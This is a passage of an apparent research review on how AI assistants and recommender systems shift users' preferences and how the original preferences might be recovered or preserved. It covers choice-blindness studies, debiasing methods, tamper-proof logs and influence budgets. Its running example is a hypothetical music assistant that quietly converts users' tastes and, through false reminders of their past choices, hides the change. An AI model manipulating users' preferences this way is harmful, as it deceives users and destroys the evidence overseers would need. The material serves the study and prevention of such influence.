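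It is harder to say how much of a particular person's original attitude returns. An average of 14% could mean that everyone kept about a seventh of the change, or that one person in seven kept all of it while everyone else went back to their old view. In the first case, almost everybody's original attitude is visible again. In the second, a minority stayed changed for as long as researchers followed them, and the average can't be used to identify who they are.

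These trials preserve a record of participants' original attitudes because the researchers ask about them first. Of the people who opposed a position before discussing it with Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' AI, 48% supported it immediately afterwards. Only the earlier ratings distinguish them from people who had supported it all along. Ordinary chatbot users don't rate their views before they ask about a topic like immigration, so no such record exists for them.

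Ordinary users also return to chatbots, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) comes closer to everyday use. Its participants talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days, and reported at the start and end whether they would choose an AI or a human for a conversation about personal issues. Their preferences shifted, even when they had not chosen the AI's support. Because the second survey came at the end of the 28 days, it could not show whether their preferences changed back after they stopped.

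A field experiment in healthcare, *Directional AI Advice* (2026), did measure later effects. Patients had access to a chatbot through a link that expired right after their visit to a doctor. Three to six months later, they were seeing doctors no more or less often than other patients, but the chatbot's effect on the medical tests they had was still there. The doctors' practice had not changed in any lasting way, so the effect seems to have come through the patients. According to the study, a single exposure may have changed what patients want and ask for, or they may have kept consulting other AI tools on their own. As with the followed accounts on X, the effect may have lasted only because the influence continued.

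The same habit complicates the comparison groups, because hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week and any control group will include some of them. A trial that assigns half its participants to one persuasive conversation measures only what that conversation adds to the participants' other chatbot use. If years of ordinary use have already moved both halves in the same direction, comparing them will not reveal that shift, for the same reason that the Meta experiment could not.

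## What people can report about preferences they used to have

The simplest way to find out what a converted user used to like is to ask them. Asking might also have filled a gap in the X experiment, which had no record of participants' earlier views on Trump or Ukraine. But asking works only if people can remember what they thought before they changed.

### Asking people who have changed their minds

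Goethals and Reckman (1973) asked high school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing children to racially integrate schools. One or two weeks later, they invited students to discuss busing in groups of four. Three members of each group were either all for busing or all against it. The fourth was secretly working for the researchers and argued persistently for the other side. Opponents of busing became much more moderate, and most supporters turned against it.

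The researchers then asked the students to recall their original answers, and reminded them that they had those answers and would check. The control group remembered accurately. Students who had been through the discussion remembered views close to their new ones. On average, the former supporters recalled opposing busing, and more strongly than the former opponents recalled opposing it. No student reported that the discussion had changed their mind.

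Ordinary forgetting can't explain this, because the control group remembered well. The students may have been embarrassed to admit that someone had persuaded them, but the warning that their answers would be checked gave them a reason to be accurate.

Bem and McConnell (1970) found the same bias in people who had, in effect, persuaded themselves by writing essays against their own position. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, participants reported their new attitude. Wood (1982), in *The retrieval of attitude relevant information from memory*, connects this result with self-perception theory, which holds that people often infer their own attitudes from present cues, much as an observer would. Whether a newly inferred attitude affects later judgements presumably depends on how easily the person can retrieve the old one and the information behind it.

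This kind of error is especially unhelpful to the music assistant. Someone who came to like A and projects that taste onto the past will say "I've always liked A", which is also what someone who really has always liked A says.

### Recollections from ten years earlier

Smith (1982), in *Recalling Attitudes*, tested memory over a much longer period. The 1982 General Social Survey, a national survey of US adults, asked people what they thought about three issues and then what they had thought ten years earlier. Smith weighted the 1982 sample to match the mix of birth years in other samples from 1972 and 1973, then compared the recollections with the views those samples had reported.

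On school busing, the recollections closely matched the earlier survey. But overall opinion on busing had hardly changed, so people who just repeated their present view would have produced much the same result. 47.0% of white respondents recalled supporting laws against interracial marriage, although only 39.3% had supported them in 1972. Support in the same age groups was still 40.5% in 1982, so these respondents, as a group, recalled a decline in support that had not happened.

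The error was largest on communism, where the share who recalled thinking it the worst form of government was 26.5 percentage points too high. People remembered becoming less hostile to it over the decade, although they had become more hostile.

Smith suggests that people who can't reconstruct an old attitude may assume it was the same as their present one, or infer what it was from what they know about changes in public opinion. They may also recall a more memorable period than the one they were asked about, such as the fiercely anti-communist early 1950s. People's present opinions would have been a better guide than their recollections to what the population had thought in the early 1970s.

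Most people nevertheless recalled having held their current view ten years earlier. The share was 92% on busing, 93% on interracial marriage and 87% on communism. When the same survey had asked people these questions twice, four to six weeks apart, only 81% to 86% had given the same answer both times. So people reported more consistency over ten years than they had shown over a few weeks. Smith notes that asking about present and past views one right after the other may have increased the agreement.

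Smith compared different samples, so the survey can't show which individuals remembered correctly. That takes a panel study, which returns to the same people. In one that Smith reviews, elderly men in Iowa tried to recall what they had said ten years before, and the share who got it right ranged from 88% on one item to 23% on another. *Stability and change in political attitudes* (Markus, 1986) also compares recalled attitudes with observed ones. Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001) cite it among studies that found political positions to be unstable over time, which is a reason to doubt people who say they have always thought as they do now.

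### When people adopt answers they never gave

People can also fail to recognise a preference that they expressed a few minutes earlier. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, showed 40 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. In three of these, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face. Participants noticed no more than a third of the swaps, even counting those who said only at the end that something had seemed strange. When they missed a swap, they gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected.

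They then chose from the same pairs again. They picked the same face 93.3% of the time when there had been no swap, 56.6% of the time after a swap, and 43.8% of the time after a swap they hadn't noticed. This means that after an unnoticed swap, they chose the face they had originally rejected more than half the time.

People's preferences seem to have changed mainly because they believed they had chosen the face they had in fact rejected. To test whether looking at that face for longer had made it more attractive, Johansson and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they gave some participants the rejected photograph to look at for ten seconds, without hiding that they had rejected it. These participants kept to their original choice 78% of the time, compared with about 62% after a swap.

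Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tried the same thing with political opinions. In their first experiment, 140 people used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with 12 proposals, such as putting Swedish schools back under state control. The tablet then moved two of each person's answers to the opposite side of the scale and displayed them for review with two unaltered ones. Participants could correct any answer, but they accepted 52% of the altered ones as their own. They rated the proposals again on paper a few minutes later and about a week later. A second experiment repeated the procedure with 232 people, who accepted 50% of the altered answers.

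The table gives the share of later answers that fell on the opposite side of the scale from the person's original answer.

| Answers | First experiment, minutes later | First experiment, a week later | Second experiment, minutes later | Second experiment, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the person accepted the change | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Altered, and the person corrected it | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
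| Not altered | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

The first row exaggerates the effect, because people mostly accepted changes to answers they were less sure of. The tablet chose at random which answers to alter, so comparing all altered answers with all unaltered ones is fairer. By that measure, the alteration moved people about 12 or 13 points on a 100-point scale after a few minutes, and 5 to 7 points after a week. Among people who accepted a false answer, those who also had to give reasons for it moved about ten points further than those who only confirmed it.

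The effect does not always last. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014), Taya, Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces in Singapore. On the same day, swaps had narrowed the gap in attractiveness ratings between chosen and rejected faces. When 25 of the 32 participants rated the faces again about 16 days later, the gap was the same whether or not there had been a swap. The original preferences had apparently returned, although a sample this small could miss a slight lasting effect. By contrast, Johansson and colleagues describe an experiment in which people only thought they had chosen between holiday destinations, and some of the resulting change in preference remained three years later.

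The finding that people accept false answers as their own has held up in several settings. Shortly before a Swedish general election, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered people's answers on the issues dividing the two main coalitions, and participants noticed no more than 22% of the changes (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). *Depolarizing American voters* (2020) found Democrats and Republicans equally susceptible to false feedback. The feedback made people see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least momentarily.

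In these experiments, a false account of what people had said was enough to change their preferences, without any persuasive arguments. An assistant that told a user who prefers B "you usually go for A" might therefore both change the user's preference and hide the change. If the assistant showed users a record of their old preferences and they agreed it was right, their agreement would be weak evidence that the record was accurate.

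### How often answers change without any influence

An observer needs to know how often people's answers change anyway before blaming a system for a changed answer. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) measured this for moral judgements. Participants repeatedly chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney, where the patients differed in eight respects, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. The main analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and six of these came up twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people would not recognise them.

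On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were least consistent when each patient had several advantages over the other. The other experiments in this section found similar figures for answers that nobody had tried to change.

| Preference or opinion | Time between answers | Answers that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Which face is more attractive (Johansson and colleagues) | Minutes | 7% and 17% in two experiments |
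| For or against a political proposal (Strandberg and colleagues) | Minutes | 11–13% |
| The same | A week | 12–17% |
| Who should receive a kidney (Keswani and colleagues) | Up to two weeks | 6–20% differed from the person's usual answer |
| Busing, interracial marriage and communism (Smith) | 4–6 weeks | 14–19% |

If someone gives their less usual answer 20% of the time, and each answer is independent of the others, any two of their answers will differ 32% of the time. A platform that compared one old answer with one new answer from each such user would find that about a third seemed to have changed their preferences, even if it had influenced nobody.

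Keswani and colleagues also trained AI models to predict each person's choices. They grouped participants by how consistently each person answered the repeated comparisons and by how closely the models fitted to that person's separate sessions agreed with one another. One type of model, trained on each person's own answers, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The difference was 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's answers.

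Models of the unstable group also tended to become less accurate over time. When models were trained on one session and tested on later ones, errors rose significantly in three cases out of four. Constant random noise would make a model inaccurate but not steadily worse, so some of these people were probably changing how they decided, or becoming more erratic.

Other participants increasingly relied on whichever factor they considered most important. They may have been getting tired or working out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that the reason affects whether an AI should follow the earlier or the later answers, and that choices alone don't reveal it. Their participants were laypeople making hypothetical decisions over a few days, so the figures are weak evidence of how much moral views drift over years.

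### Whether there was an original preference to lose

A more basic reason answers may vary is that people may have had no stored preference to recall. Research associated with the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic suggests that people often construct their preferences on the spot. Smith similarly describes most opinions as the product of an incomplete search through relevant experiences, leanings and feelings. To recall an old opinion, a person would have to put those materials together as they would have at the time, which may be impossible.

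Political scientists have long disagreed about what unstable survey answers mean. According to Lowenthal and Loewenstein, Converse found in 1964 that answers to some questions varied almost at random over time, and called them "non-attitudes". Answers on symbolic issues were much more stable. Zaller and Feldman (1992) describe the opposing view that people have stable attitudes but surveys measure them badly. They also report that when researchers interviewed people three or more times, nearly all the instability looked random rather than like a real change of mind.

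The card trick makes the puzzle harder because people who choose the same face 93% of the time appear to have a definite preference, yet many of them gave it up after a swap. Johansson and colleagues argue against concluding that these people never had a real preference, since the same reasoning would discredit many ordinary measurements of what people want. For example, participants in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, a 2012 study that altered people's answers on moral issues, missed about half of the changes, but it is hard to believe that half of Swedes have no views on the moral questions their country is debating.

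A preference that someone formed recently, or could easily have formed differently, can still be what they want. If their answers are stable before any influence, they have a preference that can be lost. Participants may well have formed their opinion of a face in the four seconds they saw the pair, but that opinion still predicted what they would choose next, and the swap made the prediction much less reliable.

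When a person's answers vary, influence can destroy the pattern in how they would have answered. A user with no fixed favourite might pick A 70% of the time while working and 30% of the time in the evening. No single answer is this user's original preference, but an assistant could use the pattern to play A during work and B in the evening. If the assistant's suggestions lead the user to pick A 80% of the time in both settings, the pattern disappears from later behaviour. The user probably couldn't reconstruct it from memory, since few people could say how often they would have chosen differently, or under what circumstances.

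Some of these losses don't matter. If a user picked A and B equally often in every situation because they enjoyed both equally, an assistant that forgot this could not choose badly, so it would not be in an epistemic trap. But someone who picks both equally often may instead still be making up their mind. Keswani and colleagues suggest that this may be true of their unstable participants, and that an AI might wait and follow the preferences they eventually form. If a system influences someone at that stage, the loss includes the preference they would have formed on their own, which even a complete record of their earlier answers might not reveal.

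### What memory preserves

People remember some preferences better than others. Smith thinks that people can probably report a past attitude almost as reliably as a present one if they held it firmly and perhaps defended it in arguments. Strandberg and colleagues found that people were more likely to correct an altered answer if their original one had been extreme or confident. People may therefore remember best the preferences that were hardest to change. A mild liking for one kind of music, for example, is easier to change and probably easier to forget.

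Asking about behaviour may help. Researchers generally believe that people remember what they did better than what they thought, although the studies Smith reviews don't all agree. A convert who insists they have always loved A may still remember going to B concerts every month.

Recollections can also preserve differences between groups even when the overall level is wrong. Smith checked 12 relationships between the three attitudes and characteristics such as sex, region and religion, and found that recall significantly distorted only one. But recall also distorted education's relationship with all three attitudes. Some of the undistorted relationships may reflect differences that still existed in 1982, which people would have reproduced by repeating their present views.

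Even heavily biased recall can provide some evidence about an individual's former preference, so the loss of evidence is not permanent. Suppose the assistant has converted every B-lover and now asks all its users which kind they used to prefer. Half of the users are converts. Of the converts, 30% remember preferring B and the rest say A, while 5% of lifelong A-lovers say B by mistake. A user who says B is then a convert with probability 86%, and a user who says A still has a 42% chance of being one. If the assistant accepts every answer, it will correctly identify the former preference of 62.5% of users, compared with 50% if it doesn't ask.

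Recollections can be informative even when they are the reverse of the truth. In Goethals and Reckman's experiment, former supporters of busing recalled more opposition to it than former opponents did. Someone who knew this could treat a memory of strong opposition as a sign of earlier support, just as the music assistant can reverse its inference after a known swap. Without that knowledge, they would wrongly infer earlier opposition.

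The size of the bias also matters. In the music example, 17.5% of users say B, and an assistant that knows both error rates can work out that half of all users are converts. If only 20% of converts remember B, the share of users who say B falls to 12.5%. An assistant that still assumed that 30% of converts remember would conclude that 30% of users were converts, instead of half.

Researchers can measure the bias by questioning people whose earlier answers they already have, as Goethals and Reckman did. But the result may not carry over to other topics, since recall in Smith's survey was about right on busing but very inaccurate on communism. The assistant also can't make up for a poor memory by asking the same user repeatedly, as it can with noisy choices, because someone who has projected A onto the past will probably do so again.

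## Recovering original preferences, or keeping them recoverable

When users can't remember what they used to like, a platform still has its data. The data mix people's own tastes with the recommender's effects, and there are several methods for trying to separate the two afterwards. The alternative is to protect the evidence before the system influences anyone.

### Subtracting the recommender from a table of ratings

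Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2016), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, start from a single table with a row for each user, a column for each item and no dates. They treat it as a sum:

observed ratings = true ratings + ratings due to the recommender.

The "true" ratings are the ones users would have given without the recommender, though friends and advertisements may still have influenced them. Any rating in the table could be a true rating or a product of the recommender's influence, so separating the two requires a model of how the recommender works.

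In Sinha and colleagues' model, the recommender uses everyone's ratings to work out which items are similar, then predicts a user's missing ratings from that user's ratings of similar items. Users accept some of these predictions, and the accepted ones enter the ratings table and affect the next round. Only interviews could establish which predictions each user accepted, so Sinha and colleagues represent acceptance by a single probability, α. They also assume that the recommender barely changes each user's average rating or the overall size of each item's ratings, that successive rounds matter less and less, and that the total effect stays finite.

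A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then breaks the table into separate patterns, each with a strength σ. One pattern might be that people who like one horror film tend to like the others. In the model, the recommender keeps every pattern and only makes it stronger:

σ_observed = σ_true / (1 − α σ_true²).

Solving for the true strength gives

σ_true = (√(1 + 4α σ_observed²) − 1) / (2α σ_observed).

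With α = 1, a pattern with a true strength of 0.1 appears in the data at 0.101, one of 0.5 at 0.67, and one of 0.9 at 4.7. The recommender inflates the dominant tastes most, and the method shrinks them back. In the model, each observed strength corresponds to exactly one true strength, which amounts to assuming that the recommender has erased nothing.

The method identified recommended ratings well in a simulation with 1,000 users and 100 items. The true ratings are unknown in real data, so Sinha and colleagues compared data sets whose history they partly knew. They plotted estimated true ratings against observed ones and flagged ratings that fell too far from a straight line.

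| Data set | Known influence on ratings | Share of ratings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Jester (jokes) | None | 4–5% |
| MusicLab, download counts hidden | None | 11% |
| MusicLab, download counts shown | Other listeners' downloads | 15% |
| Netflix | Recommender | 27% |
| MovieLens, three data sets | Recommender | 28–38% |

The order is roughly what one would hope for. But the method flagged 11% of ratings from MusicLab listeners who could not see what others had downloaded. It also flagged more ratings of beer and wine than of fine foods. This surprised Sinha and colleagues, who suggest that visible features, such as a wine's age, may lead drinkers to similar judgements. A taste that people happen to share can therefore look like one that a recommender has spread. Sinha and colleagues also did not measure α for the real data, but set it to 1 throughout because this made the effects easiest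 to see. The scores are useful for comparing data sets but are weak evidence of what any one person would have said.

### Correcting for what the system chose to show

A recommender also biases its data by choosing which items people react to. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) describes two users, one who likes drama and horror and one who likes drama and science fiction. If the system happens to start with drama, both users rate it highly. The system then keeps recommending drama and wrongly infers that they have the same taste.

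Causal adjustment for feedback loops (CAFL) gives more weight to ratings of items that the system was unlikely to show. Each rating's weight is one divided by the probability that the system would recommend that item, given its model of the user at the time. If the system would show a drama with probability 0.9 and a science fiction film with probability 0.1, a rating of the science fiction film counts nine times as much as a rating of the drama. The weighted data resemble what random recommendations would have produced, without users having to receive random recommendations.

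The weights don't work for an item that had no chance of appearing, such as a film that the system has already recommended and never repeats. For such an item, CAFL instead uses the user's reaction from a time when it could appear. This is valid only if the user would have reacted the same way at both times.

Krauth and colleagues tested CAFL on 3,000 simulated users and 1,000 items, with 20 ratings per user for training. The mean squared error of its predictions was 1.82, compared with 2.00 without correction and 1.90 for the best earlier method. In two other simulations, a model trained on randomly chosen items usually did better than CAFL. CAFL made recommendations less similar across users in one of these simulations, but in the other, both CAFL and training on random items made them more similar.

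### Why these corrections cannot reverse a conversion

Both methods treat preferences as fixed. In Sinha and colleagues' model, the true ratings never change between rounds. In Krauth and colleagues' causal diagram, one unchanging preference affects every rating, and no recommendation affects it.

Suppose the music assistant converts a B-lover to preferring A, then plays A nine times out of ten. The user gives A five stars and B two. CAFL gives each rating of B nine times the weight of a rating of A, but B's rating is still two stars, so CAFL still estimates that the user prefers A. That is correct for θt but wrong for θ0, and no choice of weights would fix it. Sinha and colleagues' method has the same problem. If every user had converted and they all gave the same ratings, the method would estimate a weaker preference for A, but it could not estimate that any of them preferred B.

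Krauth and colleagues suggest extending CAFL to preferences that vary over time by making the date an input to the model, but they report no experiment on this. With enough early ratings, the extended model could show that a user once preferred B. However, their sketch makes preference depend on the user and the date, not on what the system has shown the user, so the model could show a conversion but not whether the recommendations caused it. If the ratings began after the conversion, the model would show no change.

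### Ratings that follow the displayed prediction

Some sites tell users how many stars they will probably give a film, then ask for a rating after they have watched it. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* describes three laboratory experiments on how such predictions affect ratings. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues review these and later studies of films, television programmes, songs and jokes in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*. When researchers moved the displayed prediction by one star, the average rating moved by about 0.35 stars in the same direction, even when people had just seen the programme they were rating. In another study, people listened to samples of songs and named the price they would pay for them, and an extra star raised their offers by almost 20%.

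The prediction could distort how people report their preferences, or it could change the preferences themselves. *Reducing Recommender System Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) found that showing the prediction as a graphic instead of a number reduced the bias, though none of the designs tested removed it. The bias was larger when the prediction and the rating used the same format, which suggests that some of it arises when people translate their opinion into stars. But the review also considers that a high prediction may put people in a mood to enjoy the programme. Their rating would then accurately report a preference that the prediction had slightly changed.

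*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* explores two remedies from the same group. A redesigned user interface significantly reduced the bias while people were giving their ratings. An algorithm that adjusted the ratings afterwards proved problematic, probably because the strength of the displayed prediction's pull on ratings differs between users and between items. Suppose that a rating is a weighted average of the user's own opinion and the displayed prediction, and that a user sees a prediction of five stars and gives four. The user's own opinion is 4 stars if they ignore predictions, about 3.5 if the prediction has a weight of 0.35, and only 2.5 if the weight is 0.6. Knowing the average weight precisely doesn't narrow this range for an individual user.

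A later simulation study, *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems’ Performance*, also finds that past ratings alone are unlikely to be enough, and proposes methods that use other information a platform could collect. It finds that training on biased ratings makes later recommendations less accurate, and that large biases do disproportionate harm.

Preventing the bias looks easier. Adomavicius and colleagues report that lists of recommended items caused no discernible bias when they didn't show predicted ratings. A site could therefore recommend a film without showing how many stars the user is predicted to give it.

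### Asking before influencing

The same approach works for preferences generally. A system can collect its evidence before it does anything that might change them. The music assistant could let new users pick their own songs for a while, or ask what they like. The counterfactual agent described earlier has to predict what preferences a user would have shown under a default policy, but a system that follows that policy for a time can observe them instead.

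The assistant loses less by waiting than it may seem. Users who choose for themselves pick their favourite kind 80% of the time, while an assistant guessing between two equally common tastes is right only half the time. After three choices, the assistant could pick the right kind 89.6% of the time, so each later song it leaves to the user loses about a tenth of a point. The assistant has to decide when further evidence is no longer worth that loss.

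Asking can also influence the person, which is why Kanwal and Tran treat every way of eliciting a preference as an intervention. Someone with no strong view may settle on one option because a form made them choose. Letting people choose freely avoids leading questions, but the order of the catalogue may still affect their choices. The evidence is also "original" only in the sense that it predates this assistant. A new user may have spent years with another company's recommender, so asking them now reveals tastes that it may already have shaped.

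Researchers already routinely ask first, as in the persuasion trials described earlier. But the participants in those trials had agreed to answer questions, and users of an ordinary app may skip them or answer carelessly.

### Dated records that the system cannot alter

An answer helps later only if the system keeps it. Many systems update a person's profile as new data arrive, gradually overwriting the earlier estimate. A useful record would include each answer or choice, its date, and what the system had shown the person up to then, including any predicted ratings. Anyone who later doubted a rating could then at least see what might have influenced it.

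The system should not be able to edit this record. Users can't be relied on to notice changes, since participants in Strandberg and colleagues' experiments accepted about half of the altered answers as their own. One safeguard is for a separate organisation to keep a log that accepts new entries but no edits. Another is to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the log each day, so that anyone can detect a later change. Neither safeguard helps if the system influences people before they answer, because the log will contain the influenced answer.

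The main drawback of keeping records of people's past preferences is the risk to their privacy. Advertisers, employers and former partners could be interested in these records, and people may have good reasons to delete them. If a preference has left no other trace, deleting the record would make the loss permanent, but the person might reasonably prefer that.

In Goethals and Reckman's experiment, only the students' first questionnaires showed that the discussion had changed their minds. This is good evidence that a record can catch changes people miss, although the experiment covered a single topic over a week or two rather than years of using an app.

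A record of people's original preferences covers only what they were asked about. The X study, for example, had no earlier answers on the attitudes that changed. A designer can't know in advance which preferences a system will change, and fewer people will finish a longer questionnaire.

Recording behaviour captures more than a questionnaire but needs more interpretation. A log may show that a user played A every morning, but not whether they loved it, played it out of habit or shared the account with someone who loved it. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that a longer log would not settle this without assumptions about how people choose. A single entry may also reflect a passing mood, since people often change their answers even when nobody has influenced them. A raw log is still more useful than the system's estimate of the user's taste, because researchers can reinterpret the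 log later.

### Comparison groups left without the system

A platform could instead withhold the assistant from a random sample of people. If 40% of the sample prefers B but only 4% of users do, the platform can conclude that the assistant has lowered the share who prefer B by about 36 percentage points. A sample of 1,000 would typically estimate the share without the assistant to within about 1.5 points. Unlike the earlier calculation from the few remaining B-lovers, this method doesn't require knowing the conversion rate, and it works even if no users still prefer B.

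Such a group preserves evidence about the population but, like that earlier calculation, doesn't reveal which users are converts. The platform could narrow this down by comparing users with people in the sample who are the same age or have similar listening histories. If 90% of those people prefer B, a user who prefers A is probably a convert, but may instead be one of the other 10%.

The sample shows what people would want by now without the system. This isn't exactly what they originally wanted, because tastes change for other reasons too. To separate those changes from what people originally wanted, the platform would also need a record of their preferences from the start.

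MusicLab is a small example of the design, with about 7,100 listeners who could not see download counts and 7,200 who could. The X study shows how important such a group is, and why its members should be assigned at random, since the people who had avoided the algorithm had done so by choice. The design leaves some people without a service they might value. The group also has to exist before the system spreads, and its members are never completely unaffected because they still talk to people who use the system.

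### Recommendations that keep preferences where they are

Dean and Morgenstern look for recommendations that leave the user's taste unchanged. In their model, each recommendation pulls users towards items they like. The system scores a point for every step at which the user's taste exactly matches the original, and less as the angle between them grows. Unless an item matches the user's taste exactly, always recommending the closest one moves the user steadily towards it, and the total shortfall from a perfect score grows in proportion to the number of recommendations.

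Their solution is to choose at random among several items, with probabilities that make the shifts in the user's taste cancel out. Suppose a user's taste lies between two items, 10 degrees from one and 30 degrees from the other. Recommending an item shifts the user's taste toward it by an amount proportional to the sine of twice the angle, which is 0.34 for the nearer item and 0.87 for the farther one. The shifts balance if the system recommends the nearer item 72% of the time and the farther one 28%. The user's average rating is then about 0.95, while repeating the nearer item would start at 0.98 and approach 1. Keeping the user's taste in place therefore lowers the average rating by up to 5%.

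Balance alone isn't enough. If the two items were 50 degrees away on either side, equal probabilities would also make the pulls cancel, but any small departure from the balance point would grow. With two items at equal angles, each has to be within 45 degrees of the user for the balance to be stable. In general, the user's original taste has to be the direction in which the recommended items, taken together, pull most strongly. Mathematically, it must be the dominant eigenvector of the matrix

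Σ = α1 q1q1ᵀ + α2 q2q2ᵀ + …,

where αi is now the probability of recommending item qi. Dean and Morgenstern show how to check efficiently whether suitable probabilities exist for a given catalogue.

Dean and Morgenstern prove that, with high probability, the total shortfall under their method grows only with the logarithm of the number of recommendations. The proof assumes that the system knows the original taste, that suitable items exist, and that the effect of a recommendation decreases over time in proportion to 1/(t + s). The bound on how far the taste can stray is not useful until the number of recommendations reaches roughly 29 times s, and the theorem requires s to be large. If the effect doesn't decrease, the taste never settles completely, though it tends to stay close when each step is small. They illustrate the method with a simulation of two items, repeated 100 times, but do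 not test it on people.

As long as the method works, the user's later behaviour continues to show their original taste. But the method pulls the user towards the system's estimate of that taste, which may be wrong. If the system estimates that two users are both at 30 degrees when they are really at 25 and 35, it will give them the same mixture of items and both will drift to 30. Their later ratings will then seem to confirm the estimate. The method can therefore destroy the evidence it is meant to protect, unless the system has first learned each user's original taste accurately.

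The same pull also counteracts changes that the system didn't cause. If a friend introduces the user to something new, the recommendations tend to draw the user back to their old taste, which is a form of the lock-in described earlier.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran would allow preferences to change but limit how much of the change a system may cause. They compare the person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. The distance between the two at each step is the system's influence, and the limits are

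total of these distances over all steps ≤ B, and distance at every step ≤ δ,

where B is the budget and δ a cap. The comparison resembles the natural-shift penalty in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, except that it sets a limit instead of subtracting points.

The total counts a lasting shift again at every step. A shift of 0.1 that lasts 100 steps uses up 10 units, while a shift of 0.5 that disappears after ten steps uses up only 5. The budget therefore most tightly limits the changes that are hardest to reverse. Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits the size of the gap, so a system could reach the largest allowed gap in a single step.

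If the cap applied to each person, it would guarantee that some evidence survived. Suppose tastes lie on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system may not move anyone more than 0.1 from where they would otherwise have been. Two people who would have been at 0.3 and 0.6 must end up at least 0.1 apart, but people who would have been at 0.45 and 0.55 could both end up at 0.5. Only people who would have been more than 0.2 apart, twice the cap, are certain to remain distinguishable.

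Limits on averages offer less protection. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a hidden coin flip decides whether the system swaps each user's taste, which destroys the evidence of what they originally liked. If A-lovers and B-lovers are equally common and the platform compares only averages across all its users, it will find no change and count nothing against the budget.

Kanwal and Tran present their limits as a sketch. They do not say how large B or δ should be or which measure of distance to use, and they report no experiments. They recognise that systems can't observe preferences directly and would have to estimate them from behaviour. A randomly chosen comparison group could supply the baseline, but only as an average for the group.

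### Education, therapy and other welcome changes

Critics may object that this caution would prevent useful changes. A good teacher gives students new interests, and people often go to therapy because they want to stop wanting something. A system that always restored their original preferences would fail them.

This is a strong objection to stationary recommendations, which would hold a student to whatever they liked on the first day. How far it applies to an influence budget depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline in education could be a human tutor, which would allow about as much change as a tutor would cause. They also accept that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when a person's present course involves addiction or violence.

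People can keep a record of their original preferences and still change them. A therapy client can write down what they want at the first session and later come to want something quite different, and the therapist need not prevent this. If the client says a year later that the therapy was a success, they can use the record to compare the outcome with what they wanted at the start, as well as with what they want now.

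Kanwal and Tran found that mistaken beliefs about learning can shape students' preferences about how they are taught, and that correcting the beliefs changes the preferences. A teacher who had recorded students' beliefs and preferences before the lesson could check whether the students whose preferences changed had held the mistaken belief. If students who had never held it changed just as much, something else in the lesson was probably responsible. Without the record, the teacher could see that the students now agreed but couldn't make this comparison.

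Someone could still misuse a record to hold people to what they once wanted. A system scored on how well it satisfies original preferences, for example, might treat a client's first statement as a permanent instruction. Designers therefore have to decide whether to keep a record separately from whether to act on it. They can let people consult their own records without rewarding the system that advises them for enforcing old preferences.

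Comparison groups delay useful change for some people. Researchers who study therapies often use a waiting list so that everyone eventually gets the treatment, but the comparison ends once the people on the list are treated. Asking questions first can also be inappropriate when someone needs help urgently. A chatbot should not start with a questionnaire when a person is in distress, but it can save their opening message without delaying its reply.
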